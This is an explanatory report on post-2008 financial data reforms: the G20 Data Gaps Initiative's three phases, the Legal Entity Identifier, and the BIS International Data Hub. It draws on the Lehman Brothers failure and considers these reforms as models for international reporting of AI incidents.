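# The G20 Data Gaps Initiative and the Legal Entity Identifier as models for international AI reporting

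## What regulators could not see in the 2008 financial crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments set up two international projects to organise financial information, the G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI) and the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). Under the DGI, the world's largest economies agree to produce comparable statistics that their policymakers lack, for example on lending across borders. The LEI is a 20-character code that identifies one organisation worldwide and points to a public record about it. Both projects respond to a problem the authorities faced in September 2008, when the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and nobody could quickly work out who would lose money, or how much. Governments that want reports from the developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, so the two projects are worth examining as models.

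### One bank, many companies

Lehman's parent company filed for bankruptcy in New York on 15 September 2008, with more than $600 billion of bank and bond debt according to the BIS Quarterly Review's *Three market implications of the Lehman bankruptcy* (2008). (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is a bank for central banks that also compiles statistics on international lending.) The parent belonged to a group of legal entities, meaning organisations that can make contracts in their own names. Each entity could owe money, hold clients' assets and go bankrupt separately from the rest. A firm that had traded with "Lehman" had signed with one of these entities, which was its counterparty, or the other party to the financial contract. The firm's chance of getting its money back depended largely on what that entity owned.

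Even the number of entities in Lehman Brothers is uncertain. A 2010 report that the BIS published for the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, gives 2,985 legal entities in some 50 countries. *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, by Fleming and Sarkar, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries. An internal Lehman document refers to over 1,200 consolidated subsidiaries, companies whose accounts the parent merged into its own. *How Lehman was carved up, and hedge funds won big*, an article in the trade magazine IFR, gives more than 7,000 legal entities in 40 countries. Differences of definition probably explain much of this variation. Still, the largest count is more than thirty times the smallest, even though courts and officials have spent years examining the failed bank.

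The number of legal entities alone would not have shown regulators which one mattered. According to the BIS report, staff could make a trade in one company and book it in another, and lines of business did not necessarily match legal entities. The US Securities and Exchange Commission monitored the parent, regulators abroad supervised many of the subsidiaries, and other entities had no regulator. The report says structures this complex are common among large international financial firms.

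Many hedge funds had placed assets with Lehman's brokerage companies in various countries as security for loans, and Lehman could reuse those assets to meet its own obligations. When the group failed, many funds suddenly lost access to their assets, according to the BIS Quarterly Review. Whether and when a fund could get its assets back depended on its contracts and on the legal proceedings in each country.

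### Debts that nobody could add up

The most worrying questions were about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's solvency. Lehman was party to more than 900,000 of them, according to Fleming and Sarkar. *Towards a common financial language*, a 2012 speech by Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, compares Lehman's exposures with those of the hedge fund LTCM. When LTCM collapsed in 1998, it had $150 billion of exposures in privately negotiated derivatives with a handful of Wall Street firms. Lehman had $800 billion with thousands of counterparties, and the data needed to monitor that network meaningfully did not exist.

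The market for credit default swaps shows the effects of this lack of information. A credit default swap works like insurance on a borrower, with the seller paying the buyer if the borrower defaults. Many firms had sold swaps on Lehman. The BIS Quarterly Review notes that on the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, there was no hard public information on how many of these contracts existed or how much cash the sellers would need. In October the widely quoted figure was about $400 billion, as Euromoney's *Protection sellers face high payouts in Lehman CDS auction* reported. The Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation (DTCC), an American company that keeps records of such trades, published its own count of $72 billion. It estimated that only about $6 billion would change hands after firms subtracted what they were due from what they owed. Net payments on 21 October came to $5.2 billion.

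The $400 billion figure is more fairly compared with $72 billion than with $5.2 billion, because the first two are gross amounts and the last is net. Some of the difference between the gross figures may be contracts outside DTCC's records. Even so, the market had to prepare for payments that turned out to be modest. The uncertainty probably added to the turbulence in money markets after the filing, although DTCC already held the records that later eased concerns.

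Financial firms could see their own exposures little better than regulators could. Citing a study by bank supervisors, Haldane reported that the best-run firms took hours or days to add up their exposures and some took weeks. Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017) notes that, before the crisis, even an informed observer might have believed that the head of a big financial firm could push a button and see its exposure to any other firm in the world. Banks had tended to add a new computer system for each new product, and the systems could not exchange data properly. The court-appointed examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy faced a patchwork of over 2,600 software systems and applications, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight.

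*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) states that Lehman had roughly 450 risk management professionals by 2008 and that the industry widely regarded its risk function as among the best. Yet Haldane recounts that in the months before Lehman failed, the risk reports to its board left out a $6 billion exposure to commercial property.

The Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, writes that regulators were unsure what would happen if Lehman Brothers failed, in part because the industry had no common standard for linking financial data to the entities concerned.

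### Weeks for some answers, years for others

Fleming and Sarkar found that Lehman's smaller derivatives counterparties ended their contracts within weeks. The contracts of large institutions, which were few but significant in value, took several years to terminate. After termination, the parties must still agree what each contract was worth. Creditors filed about $1.2 trillion of claims against the estate, more than three times the $362 billion estimated early on to be allowable. When Haldane spoke in March 2012, insolvency practitioners had been reconciling competing claims for three and a half years and had many more years of work ahead. Octus' *Lehman Brothers Europe Closes 17-Year Chapter as Court Ends Historic Administration* reports that Lehman's main London company stayed in administration for 17 years. By the end, the company had paid its creditors in full, with interest.

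Missing data explain only part of these delays. Lehman engaged bankruptcy lawyers only five days before it filed, and the court then had to analyse some of its more complicated securities for the first time, as Fleming and Sarkar show. Lehman's companies outside the United States were subject to the insolvency laws of more than eighty jurisdictions. Officials running the separate national proceedings barely coordinated, and sometimes could not, because each had a duty to the creditors of one entity. A good register of companies would have shortened the search for who owed whom, but it would not have helped decide which creditors came first.

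### The same bank under three names

In 2008, regulators had no way to tell whether two records concerned the same firm, and they had no totals measured the same way across countries.

An identifier is a code that stands for only one thing. Finance had too many identifiers for firms. The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) names several that are still used alongside the LEI, including the BIC, used by banks in payment messages, the AVID, from a commercial data company, and the RSSD ID, from the US Federal Reserve. The same bank can therefore appear in three databases under three different codes and three spellings of its name. A Federal Reserve paper that argued for a universal code called some kinds of analysis "incredibly difficult" because there were so many proprietary identifiers.

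In a hypothetical case, a bank called Norland is in trouble, and authorities in three countries each look up how much it owes to firms in their country.

| Authority | Name on record | Code on record | Owed to local firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Norland Bank plc | Company register number 0482217 | $300 million |
| Country B | NORLAND BK LDN | Payment code NRLNGB2L | $450 million |
| Country C | Northern Land Bank (a former name) | Data vendor's code 77-3109 | $250 million |

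The three records describe one borrower that owes $1 billion, but a computer that matches them by name or by code finds three borrowers, the largest of which owes $450 million. If each authority's threshold for concern is $500 million, none of them will see a problem. Matching on similar names would probably join the records from Countries A and B but miss the one from Country C. It may also add the wrong debts to the total if there is an unrelated bank called Norland Bank. Once all three records carry the same code, a computer can add up the debts with a single instruction.

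A shared code for Norland would still not show that Norland owns another company with its own debts. That requires a record of which entity owns which, updated as groups buy, sell and create companies. The Federal Reserve paper included this in its definition of a useful system, which had to identify entities and their legal relationships with parents and subsidiaries, track changes in those relationships, and add new entities quickly.

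### The same loan under two rules

Totals can mislead even when everyone knows who the borrower is. Suppose that banks in Country A and Country B each lend $100 million to the London subsidiary of an American company, and that the American parent guarantees both loans. Statisticians in Country A record the loan under the immediate borrower's country, Britain. Those in Country B record it on an "ultimate risk" basis, under the country of whoever must pay in the end, which is the United States. An analyst who adds up the two countries' figures will find $100 million lent to Britain and $100 million lent to the United States. If both countries used the same rule, the total would be $200 million to Britain or $200 million to the United States, depending on whether the analyst wanted to know who borrowed the money or who must ultimately repay it.

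The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published indicators of the health of each country's banks, but national accounting standards differed, so a ratio did not mean quite the same thing in one country as in another. Some figures were missing. IMF slides from 2010 show that eight of the G20 economies did not report monetary and financial data in the format of the IMF's manual, seven did not report gross government debt, and five reported no government finance statistics to the IMF's statistics department.

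The loans to Britain and the United States in this example are aggregate data, which are totals across many firms. The Norland records are entity-level data, which name the firm. Aggregates show how large a flow is and are easier to share because they seldom expose one firm's business, but they can hide important details. Lehman's own reports had this problem. According to Haldane, its fixed income, property and high-yield businesses were each over their risk limits from the middle of 2007, while the total for the whole firm stayed within its limit. Entity-level data would show where the excess lay, but firms and supervisors generally treat them as confidential. The DGI works mainly to make totals comparable, while the LEI identifies legal entities, and progress on one does not bring progress on the other.

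### The request of 2009

The crisis brought these matters to the G20, a forum of governments that in 2009 comprised nineteen countries and the European Union. Its finance ministers and central bank governors had met since 1999, according to a University of Toronto background paper, and its leaders held their second summit in London in April 2009. The G20 has no statistical office, so it turned to bodies with staff and expertise. The IMF, which lends to governments in difficulty and monitors their economies, also writes many of the manuals that national statisticians follow. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions are not legally binding. The BIS already collected banking statistics from central banks.

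In April 2009 a G20 working group called on the IMF and the FSB's predecessor to "explore gaps and provide appropriate proposals for strengthening data collection". The IMF and FSB responded that October with *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009). According to the report, a lack of proper statistics did not cause the crisis but did affect how it unfolded. Events caught markets and policymakers unprepared in areas that existing sources covered badly, such as the links between large banks in different countries. Some useful figures, including those on banks' exposures across borders, existed but arrived too late. The report proposed common reporting templates for the largest institutions, since authorities can add up and compare returns only if every country asks for the same items in the same form. Ministers and governors endorsed its 20 recommendations later that year, and these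 became the DGI, according to the IMF's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative* page. The G20 backed a Legal Entity Identifier in 2011.

AI developers, their models and the resulting harms cross borders in much the same way. A company can train a model in one country and offer it in many others through subsidiaries and resellers, under more than one product name. But the duty to report an incident comes from national or European Union law. Two authorities may each receive a report about the same model and have no way to tell that it is the same one.

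## The G20 Data Gaps Initiative, 2009 to 2027

The DGI began in 2009 with 20 recommendations and is now in its third phase, which is due to end in 2027. Governments take part voluntarily and have published many statistics in a common form, but the work has been slow, and some of the figures regulators lacked in 2008 are still incomplete.

### Three phases

According to the IMF's list of DGI documents, the IMF and the FSB published a plan in May 2010 with a timetable for each outstanding recommendation. They took until September 2014, almost five years into the first phase, to publish benchmarks for deciding when a recommendation was complete. A year later they reported the "substantial completion" of the 20 recommendations and proposed a second phase.

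G20 ministers endorsed that phase in September 2015, with 20 new or revised recommendations. Its aim was regular publication of comparable figures, on risks within the financial sector and on the ways trouble spreads between sectors and countries. The subjects included bonds, cross-border bank lending, government debt and property prices. (The 2009 proposal for common templates for the largest banks led to a separate hub for confidential data.)

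The second phase ended on schedule in December 2021, and a completion report followed in June 2022, but the work was not complete. The IMF lists eight areas in which some economies still had gaps:

- loans of securities and similar transactions
- securities statistics
- accounts for each sector of the economy
- countries' foreign assets and liabilities
- international banking statistics
- the cross-border exposures of companies other than banks
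- public sector debt
- commercial property prices

Several of these directly concern the questions that regulators could not answer about Lehman. Participants agreed to continue working on them, with a yearly check.

The third phase covers different subjects. G20 leaders welcomed its workplan at their Bali summit in November 2022, and work began in 2023. Seven of its 14 recommendations concern climate change, including emissions by industry, green bonds and subsidies. Two cover the distribution of household income and wealth, three cover fintech (financial services delivered through new technology), and the last two deal with statisticians' access to data held by companies and by other public bodies. According to the IMF staff's October 2025 progress report, the recommendations reflected the G20's priorities at the time.

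### From recommendation to published series

For example, in the second phase, economies were asked to report the amount of debt securities (tradable loans such as bonds) their residents had issued and who held them.

Statisticians define debt securities using the *Handbook on Securities Statistics*, an international manual. A template then sets out the items that every country must fill in. The IMF describes three tables for securities issued, covering the amount outstanding at nominal value, the amount outstanding at market value, and net transactions during the quarter. Each table breaks the figures down by currency, maturity, type of interest rate, the issuer's sector and the market where the issuer sold the security.

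Suppose a Brazilian manufacturer sells $100 million of five-year, fixed-rate dollar bonds in London. The compiler in Brazil enters them under non-financial companies, foreign currency, long maturity, fixed rate and international market. The nominal table shows $100 million. If the price of the bonds then falls by a tenth, the market-value table shows $90 million. If the company buys back a fifth of the bonds at the lower price, the transactions table shows minus $18 million, and the amount outstanding falls to $80 million in the nominal table and $72 million in the market-value table. All of these figures are correct, but adding one country's nominal figures to another's market values would produce a meaningless total.

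The tables cover issuers resident in the reporting country. If the manufacturer had sold the bonds through a subsidiary in Luxembourg, they would have appeared in Luxembourg's figures. In October 2015 the DGI produced a reference document that compared how different statistical systems define a corporate group and suggested ways to measure the position of a whole group.

The third requirement is source data, which countries get from different places. Australia's figures match those in its quarterly national accounts. The Dutch central bank compiles its newer climate finance statistics from data on individual securities and combines them with outside databases on companies' environmental records, according to the IMF's *2025 DGI-3 Global Conference Key Takeaways* (2025).

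Before regular reporting begins, a trial shows whether countries can fill in the template. The clearest recent example is the trial for digital money, which covers central banks' digital currencies, stablecoins (crypto assets designed to hold a steady value) and other crypto assets. Participants endorsed three templates at a workshop in Riyadh in May 2025 and began a test collection in July. The templates separate core items from advanced ones, so a country with poor data can still report something. Compilers may use regulators' returns, household surveys, public blockchain transaction records or commercial data, as long as they explain their sources and estimates.

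Publication is the last step, and it can be gradual. Brazil sent its first table on debt securities to the BIS in June 2019, its second in January 2022, and two more in October 2022 and January 2023. Argentina now reports 340 series every quarter on securities issued, and the BIS publishes them. But Argentina made no commitment to report who holds the securities, so its figures show who has borrowed and in what form, but not which investors would lose money if a borrower defaulted.

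An international count of AI incidents would require the same kind of decisions. If a faulty model harms users in ten countries, governments would have to agree on whether that is one incident or ten, and on which government should report it.

### Who runs the DGI

The IMF describes the DGI's recommendations as voluntary, for countries to follow "to the extent that they are a priority" and resources allow. The 25 participating economies are the G20's 20 members as of 2009, including the European Union, and five other members of the FSB: Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland.

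The Inter-Agency Group on Economic and Financial Statistics (IAG) coordinates the work. International organisations formed it in late 2008, and the IMF chairs it. The other members include the BIS, the European Central Bank (ECB), the European Union's statistical office, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the United Nations and the World Bank. The group meets about once a quarter, mostly by video, and tries to stop its members from asking countries for the same data twice. The IMF also provides the DGI's secretariat and reports to G20 ministers every year.

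Task teams do most of the technical work. The organisation with the most relevant mandate provides each team's chair and secretariat, and the participating economies provide specialists. The OECD, for example, leads on household income, the FSB on lending by fintech companies, and the BIS and ECB on climate finance. The teams review existing sources, write definitions and templates, run trials and check results. In each economy, a coordinator deals with the secretariat and tries to keep the statistical office, central bank and ministries working together.

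The DGI lets economies aim at different levels. Most recommendations have a target and an easier "second-best" target. South Africa, for instance, plans to meet the second-best target on household income by publishing figures every three years. For climate finance, each economy chooses which series it will report and by when. All but three have made such commitments, which together cover more than 20,000 new time series.

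Once a year the IAG asks each economy to place itself in one of four categories for each recommendation:

- The gap is closed, because the data are on an official government website.
- The economy is addressing the gap, which means that it has allocated resources and has a programme of work or a plan to start one.
- The gap is not material, because the missing data do not hold back policy.
- The gap is not an immediate priority. The economy accepts that policymakers need the data but cannot spare the resources.

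The answers appear in a public dashboard that names every economy. They are mainly self-assessments, but in 2025 the task team chairs made a first assessment for each economy, and the IMF used it where an economy did not reply to the survey.

### The readiness test

By 2025 the IMF was also rating the readiness of the recommendations themselves. National statisticians need three inputs: an agreed method, a reporting template, and source data with the tools to process them. A recommendation has high readiness if all three exist, moderate if two exist, and low otherwise. Eight of the first 12 recommendations scored high and four scored moderate. The last two, on access to data and data sharing, are not rated because they do not ask for a particular statistic.

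The next table combines these ratings with the results of the August 2025 survey. Each number is a count of economies.

| Recommendation | Readiness | Closed | Being addressed | Not material | Not a priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emissions by industry and national carbon footprints | High | 7 | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| 2. Energy accounts | High | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 3. Carbon footprints of foreign direct investment | Moderate | 5 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
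| 4. Climate finance | High | 0 | 22 | 0 | 3 |
| 5. Indicators of future climate risks | Moderate | 1 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| 6. Subsidies that affect the climate | Moderate | 0 | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| 7. Spending on climate mitigation and adaptation | Moderate | 0 | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| 8. Household income, consumption and savings | High | 2 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| 9. Household wealth | High | 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10. Fintech credit | High | 2 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
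| 11. Digital money | High | 0 | 17 | 0 | 8 |
| 12. Financial inclusion through fintech | High | 0 | 16 | 2 | 7 |
| **Total** | | **38** | **187** | **5** | **70** |

The programme has 12 recommendations and covers 25 economies, which gives 300 pairings to assess. Almost three years into the five-year programme, the gaps in 38 pairings, or about 13 percent, counted as closed. Another 62 percent were classed as being addressed, but this figure is not very informative because the category includes both economies about to publish and those with only a funded plan.

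More than half of the closed cells belong to the first two recommendations, for which international methods already existed when the phase began. Energy accounts, which show the industries and households that supply and use energy, made the most progress, rising from 11 closed cells in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Emissions and national carbon footprints had seven closed cells in both 2023 and 2025.

Foreign direct investment, meaning investment that gives a company lasting influence over a business abroad, has five closed cells. According to the progress report, these economies supply the inputs for estimating a carbon footprint, and the task team will still have to produce the estimates. The report adds that four economies with closed status met only the second-best target. A user looking for finished carbon footprints should probably not count the five cells, which would leave 33 closed cells.

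High readiness was a poor guide to results. Of the 200 cells for the eight recommendations with high readiness, 32 are closed. Climate finance, digital money and financial inclusion have a method, a template and identified sources, but no economy has closed any of them. The readiness test seems to measure whether suitable kinds of source data exist somewhere, even if some national statisticians cannot get them. Economies reported trouble obtaining data for household income, household wealth and digital money, all of which have high readiness.

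In 2024, South Korea and the European Union counted the data gap on household income, consumption and savings as closed. The 2025 report moved both to the category for gaps being addressed, because they did not publish their results within 18 months of the period concerned. This is evidence that the self-assessments are subject to some checking. It also shows the value of a precise target, since there would have been no clear ground for the change without the 18-month limit.

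### Why the gaps stay open

Economies told the IMF that access to data was a major difficulty. The data they need often belong to private companies, tax offices or regulators, and may be too coarse, late or incomplete for statistics. In some countries, the statistical office and the institution with the data were still negotiating an agreement to share them.

The digital money workshop produced specific examples. Spain was unsure whether European Union confidentiality rules allow statisticians to use supervisors' data. Switzerland and the Netherlands had little information because crypto firms there had no duty to report it. Argentina requires such firms to register with its securities regulator and report to it, but the returns do not include the items the DGI needs.

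Statisticians sometimes do not know which companies to count. In 2024 the FSB used a common template for its first collection of data on lending through digital platforms that banks do not operate, but countries disagreed about which companies to include. Ten jurisdictions replied, reporting about $40 billion of such lending in total. According to the IMF's summary of the 2025 conference, they had difficulty identifying the lenders, and participants suggested that economies share lists of their fintech companies so that everyone would classify them in the same way.

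Other economies cited shortages of money, staff and expertise, changes in national policy, and competing demands from other international projects.

The task teams have tried to reduce the work by building shared tools. One from the OECD reconciles household surveys with the national accounts, the official totals for the whole economy. The two rarely agree, partly because people forget or conceal income and partly because surveys miss the very rich. If households in a survey report $80 billion of consumption and the national accounts show $100 billion, the tool in the simplest case multiplies each household's figure by 1.25 to match the national total. For the richest households it also fits a Pareto curve, which describes how quickly the number of people falls as incomes rise. The adjusted data show how much of the national total belongs to each fifth of the population.

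By June 2025, 35 countries had reported results on household income and 24 on wealth, including some outside the G20. The ECB had shared its own program for wealth statistics with 21 EU countries. The IMF, with the United Nations and the OECD, is developing spreadsheet tools that convert existing emissions inventories and energy balances into the accounts that the DGI requires.

However, national statisticians do not want international organisations to take over their figures. At the 2025 conference, panellists named four conditions for using jointly produced estimates as official statistics. The national office must approve the sources and method, and it must be able to audit any processing done elsewhere. Users must be able to tell the joint estimates from the office's own, and someone must guarantee that production will continue for years.

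Statistical agencies also need access to companies' records, which a tool cannot provide. In December 2024 the European Union amended its law on statistics to create a general obligation for private data holders to make their data available for European statistics. In 2025, eleven of the 25 economies reported better data access or sharing, ten reported no change and four did not answer.

### Banking figures that are still incomplete

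The oldest part of the programme, international banking statistics, gives a better idea of what voluntary commitments achieve over a long period. These statistics come in two sets. The locational set records the business of bank offices in a country, whoever owns them. The consolidated set records the worldwide lending of banking groups headquartered in a country, including lending by their foreign branches and subsidiaries but excluding loans between offices of the same group. Regulators need the consolidated set to know how much a country's banks could lose abroad.

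China, home to some of the world's largest banks, does not yet fully comply with the requirements for consolidated statistics. Its financial regulator has set up a preliminary framework, but according to the IMF's 2025 report, the data are not good enough. The stated reason is that such detailed reporting requires advanced systems for collecting data across borders. South Africa had reported locational statistics since 2013 but had made no progress on the consolidated set. Saudi Arabia had submitted locational figures and started work on the others. The United States was still developing the part of its locational reporting that covers banks' local business. Türkiye had no plans to report one locational item, banks' positions with residents of Türkiye.

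Among these gaps, a missing breakdown of domestic lending matters less than incomplete figures for a large banking system's foreign lending. Still, the consolidated figures concern the problem that prompted the DGI, and they remain incomplete after 16 years of meetings and yearly reports.

But the same report also lists progress that economies made after the second phase had formally ended. China has sent quarterly indicators of its banks' health to the IMF on a new template since late 2022, and worked with the IMF to revise the figures back to 2015. It has also completed its work on two surveys of cross-border investment. Australia began sending securities statistics to the BIS in July 2023. Türkiye started publishing a commercial property price index in February 2024, with figures back to 2015. Hong Kong adopted the BIS's 2019 guidelines for banking statistics from December 2024.

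### Does a voluntary programme drift?

A programme that depends on the G20's interest may drift from its original purpose when that interest shifts. The DGI's record gives some support to this concern. The programme was set up to fill data gaps exposed by a banking crisis, but by 2022 half of its new recommendations were about climate change, while part of the work on banks was unfinished. At the 2025 conference, the IMF named a shortage of resources and "reduced engagement due to shifting policy priorities" as risks to the third phase.

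The G20's priorities shifted in 2026, when the United States held the presidency and focused on deregulation, energy abundance and innovative technology, according to the Center for Global Development's *What the Data Show about the G20’s Progress on Care* (2026). Earlier presidencies had championed subjects such as equality and climate justice, which are much closer to those of the DGI's third phase. In April, the US Treasury's *Chair’s Statement of the United States G20 Presidency* (2026) dealt mainly with food and fertiliser supplies. The Treasury's longer *G20 Chair’s Statement* (2026), from the finance ministers' meeting in Asheville that ended on 1 September, welcomed a streamlined agenda. Neither statement mentions the DGI. The ministers had acknowledged the DGI's progress in October 2025, under the South African presidency, according to the IMF's press release *The Third Phase of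 the G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-3) Delivers Insights* (2025).

Two statements do not mention the work, but this is weak evidence that governments have stopped it, because statistical offices and central banks do most of it. Ministers also still want new statistics. The Asheville statement contains a request for the IMF and OECD to improve their data on global imbalances, meaning large and lasting trade and financial surpluses and deficits, including data on "non-market policies and practices". China objected to four paragraphs of the statement, including the one with this request. Governments evidently find it harder to agree on what to measure when the figures could be used to criticise one of them.

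The case for the DGI is that peer pressure and shared tools produced comparable series without legal power. It is hard to tell how much the DGI contributed, because every large economy takes part, which leaves no similar group for comparison. Some countries would have improved their statistics anyway, and EU members also have legal duties to report. But political attention alone can't easily explain why reporting continued after 2021, since ministers had by then moved on to a new list. Permanent organisations such as the BIS and the IMF kept asking for the figures and had systems for storing them.

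Outside review can also help a country decide which work to drop. South Africa's central bank wanted a better index of commercial property prices, and the IMF reviewed its method in 2023. The reviewers questioned whether the refinements were worth making if the index served only to adjust the national accounts for inflation. They suggested focusing on financial stability, and the bank is now looking at signs of market stress such as vacancy rates and rental yields.

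Voluntary commitments seem to work when an economy already has most of the data and can use the result at home. They have achieved less where a country needs a new law, access to private records or an expensive system for collecting data from abroad. An AI reporting scheme on the same model would probably get comparable counts from governments that already require developers to report incidents, and little from others.

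### After 2027

The task teams' mandate runs to December 2027. The IMF planned a global conference for June 2026, and its work programme for the year prioritised finishing methods and templates and publishing experimental estimates. For climate finance, most economies plan to report holdings of green and similar debt by the end of 2026 or 2027. Those that committed to reporting figures on green shares plan to do so by the end of 2027.

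The DGI's future after 2027 was undecided in late 2025. Participants in the Cape Town conference discussed a more flexible arrangement in which the DGI would take on new gaps as they arise and close old ones. They also warned of "initiative fatigue" if the list kept growing. The IAG agreed to develop rules for closing recommendations and to explore a process for adding new ones, for inclusion in the 2026 progress report.

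Under the IMF's preliminary proposal, a recommendation would move from implementation to monitoring once it had an endorsed method, reporting templates and at least one round of published data from every economy that had committed to a target. Task teams could then wind down, although participants wanted monitoring to continue, ideally with peer review. The publication requirement applies only to economies that made a commitment. For example, nine of the 25 economies do not treat household wealth as a priority. If they made no commitment, the household wealth recommendation could move to monitoring without any data from them.

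## Sharing confidential data between national authorities

The DGI's published totals can show how much a country's banks have lent abroad, but not which bank would be in trouble if a particular borrower defaulted. Supervisors hold such details about their own banks and keep them confidential, partly because lenders might rush to withdraw money from a bank that looked weak. Since 2013 a small group of supervisors has pooled some of this information through the International Data Hub at the BIS, which grew out of two of the DGI's first recommendations. The hub covers about 30 large banks. A newer attempt to fill similar gaps for hedge funds is behind schedule, in part because the law restricts what authorities can share with each other.

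### A table of banks and insurers

The method behind the International Data Hub predates the 2008 crisis. In the mid-2000s, large banks were buying highly rated securities and insuring them with credit default swaps from specialist insurers. Hsu (2023) gives an example in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*. The securities yield 0.25 percent, the protection costs 0.15 percent, and the bank keeps 0.10 percent, seemingly without risk. The bank would lose money only if both the security and the insurer defaulted, which was improbable according to most models. Most risk reports to senior managers did not show the trade.

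Hsu, who by 2023 was acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, worked at the Securities and Exchange Commission at the time. Examiners there and analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed the trade at about the same time and compared notes. They drew up a table showing how much protection each bank had bought from each insurer. Hsu recalls that the totals were "eye-opening".

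Here is the same kind of table for three invented banks, each in a different country, that have bought protection from two insurers, Harbour and Summit. The figures are what each insurer would owe, in billions of dollars, if the protected securities became worthless.

| Bank | Owed by Harbour | Owed by Summit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (Country A) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Birch (Country B) | 5 | 4 | 9 |
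| Cedar (Country C) | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **18** | **5** | **23** |

Suppose that Harbour has $9 billion to pay claims. Each supervisor sees only the row for its own bank, and Harbour could pay any one of the three banks in full. But the claims in the Harbour column add up to $18 billion. If they all arrive together, Harbour can pay only 50 cents on the dollar, and the banks lose a total of $9 billion. No supervisor could have worked this out from its own records, however good they were.

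During the 2008 crisis, the Senior Supervisors Group, a forum for supervisors of large international banks, used the New York table as a template to find out which banks shared exposures to firms such as Lehman and the insurer AIG. The group later added loans, secured borrowing and other kinds of exposure. It handed its report to the BIS when the hub opened, and several people who had set up the report went to work on the hub.

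### What the banks report

The FSB proposed a design for the hub's data in its consultation paper *Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011). The details below come from that paper, and the final templates may differ.

The first template covers exposures between named institutions. Each bank lists the 50 counterparties that owe it the most and divides each exposure among eight types of instrument, such as loans, derivatives and repos (short-term loans secured on bonds or other securities). Exposures are reported between whole groups, so a loan from Alder's London subsidiary to Harbour's Bermuda subsidiary counts as a loan from Alder to Harbour. The bank also calculates how much it could lose after counting collateral and protection. If Harbour owes Alder $500 million on derivatives, and Alder holds $300 million of Harbour's collateral and has bought $50 million of protection from a third party,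 Alder's net exposure is $150 million.

A second template covers funding, because a bank can fail when its lenders refuse to renew their loans. Each bank names the 50 firms that lend it the most and breaks down what it owes them by instrument type and time left until repayment. The FSB proposed to collect both templates weekly or monthly, with a delay of only three days.

The third template contains each bank's balance sheet, broken down by country, sector, instrument, currency and maturity. It would show, for example, whether several banks were increasing property lending in the same country, but it does not name counterparties. The FSB proposed quarterly reports, due after four weeks and ready for use after six.

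The FSB had to decide how far to combine the five breakdowns. Its most detailed option had 30 countries, 12 sectors, 10 instruments, 7 currencies and 5 maturity bands. Combining all of them gives 126,000 possible cells for each bank and each measure of exposure. The alternative was two smaller tables, one by country, sector and instrument and the other by instrument, currency and maturity, with 3,950 cells in total. With the smaller tables, a supervisor could see how much a bank had lent to Italian insurers and how much of its lending was in dollars and for less than a month, but not how much of its lending to Italian insurers was short-term and in dollars. The FSB asked banks to rate the cost of each option from 1 to 5.

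The FSB originally planned to introduce all three templates by the end of 2014. Supervisors began collecting exposure data in March 2013, according to the FSB (2013). A year later, the FSB (2014) expected funding data to follow in 2015 and had only a roadmap for the detailed balance sheets. By 2023, the hub held credit, funding and balance sheet data in monthly and quarterly datasets, according to Hsu.

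The templates also changed after banks had built systems to fill them in. Revisions to the first phase included separate templates for exposures to governments and to clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it. In its comments on the revisions, the IIF (2014), an association of financial firms, asked the hub to allow more time and run trial submissions.

### From the bank to the hub

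A bank fills in the reporting templates and sends them to the authority that supervises it in its home country, rather than directly to the BIS. That authority already has the legal power to demand information from the bank, so the BIS hub does not need that power. The authority compiles the returns and sends them to the hub, where BIS staff store and combine them. A technical group of specialists helps check the quality of the data.

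To combine the returns, the hub must match counterparties whose names differ from one return to the next. The 2011 paper therefore called for a consistent register of the major banks' group structures, and the FSB saw merit in publishing it. The paper also welcomed the proposed LEI.

The FSB also wanted banks to provide some data only when supervisors asked for it. Banks would prepare certain tables in advance so they could produce them at short notice, and they would have to answer one-off requests about new kinds of risk. This would cost less than constant reporting, and it might suit AI incidents, because regulators can't list in advance every question they will need to ask.

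### Who may see what

Supervisors share this information under a multilateral framework that commits them all to the same rules. The FSB announced when the hub opened that it would hold the confidential data centrally and that only participating national supervisors would receive reports based on them. A supervisor therefore sends data on its own banks and gets back an analysis of all the banks, but not a copy of the database. Senior officials from the participating authorities sit on the Hub Governance Group, which oversees how the data are collected and shared.

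The BIS provides the reports only to designated staff at supervisors in the reporting banks' home countries. The reports cover links among these banks and their exposures to key counterparties, so they presumably name at least some firms. It is unclear from the public descriptions how much detail a supervisor in one country gets about a bank in another.

International bodies receive only aggregate figures, in occasional special reports to designated staff at selected institutions. Every home supervisor must approve a report first, so any one of them can block it. The recipients in 2023 were the IMF, the FSB and the BIS itself, according to Hsu. The inclusion of the BIS suggests that the hub's staff keep the named data from the rest of the organisation. Nobody outside these bodies can receive the data.

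Access has therefore widened a little since 2013, when the FSB's announcement mentioned only national supervisors. But the IMF still cannot see which bank is exposed to which borrower.

Banks had worried about confidentiality from the start. The GFMA, an association of financial firms, joined the IIF in urging the FSB to clarify who would use the data and how it would protect them, and to consult on the arrangements. The hub has sound protection for confidential data and formal agreements on governance, both of which the Irving Fisher Committee, a group of central bank statisticians, later included among its good practices for data sharing.

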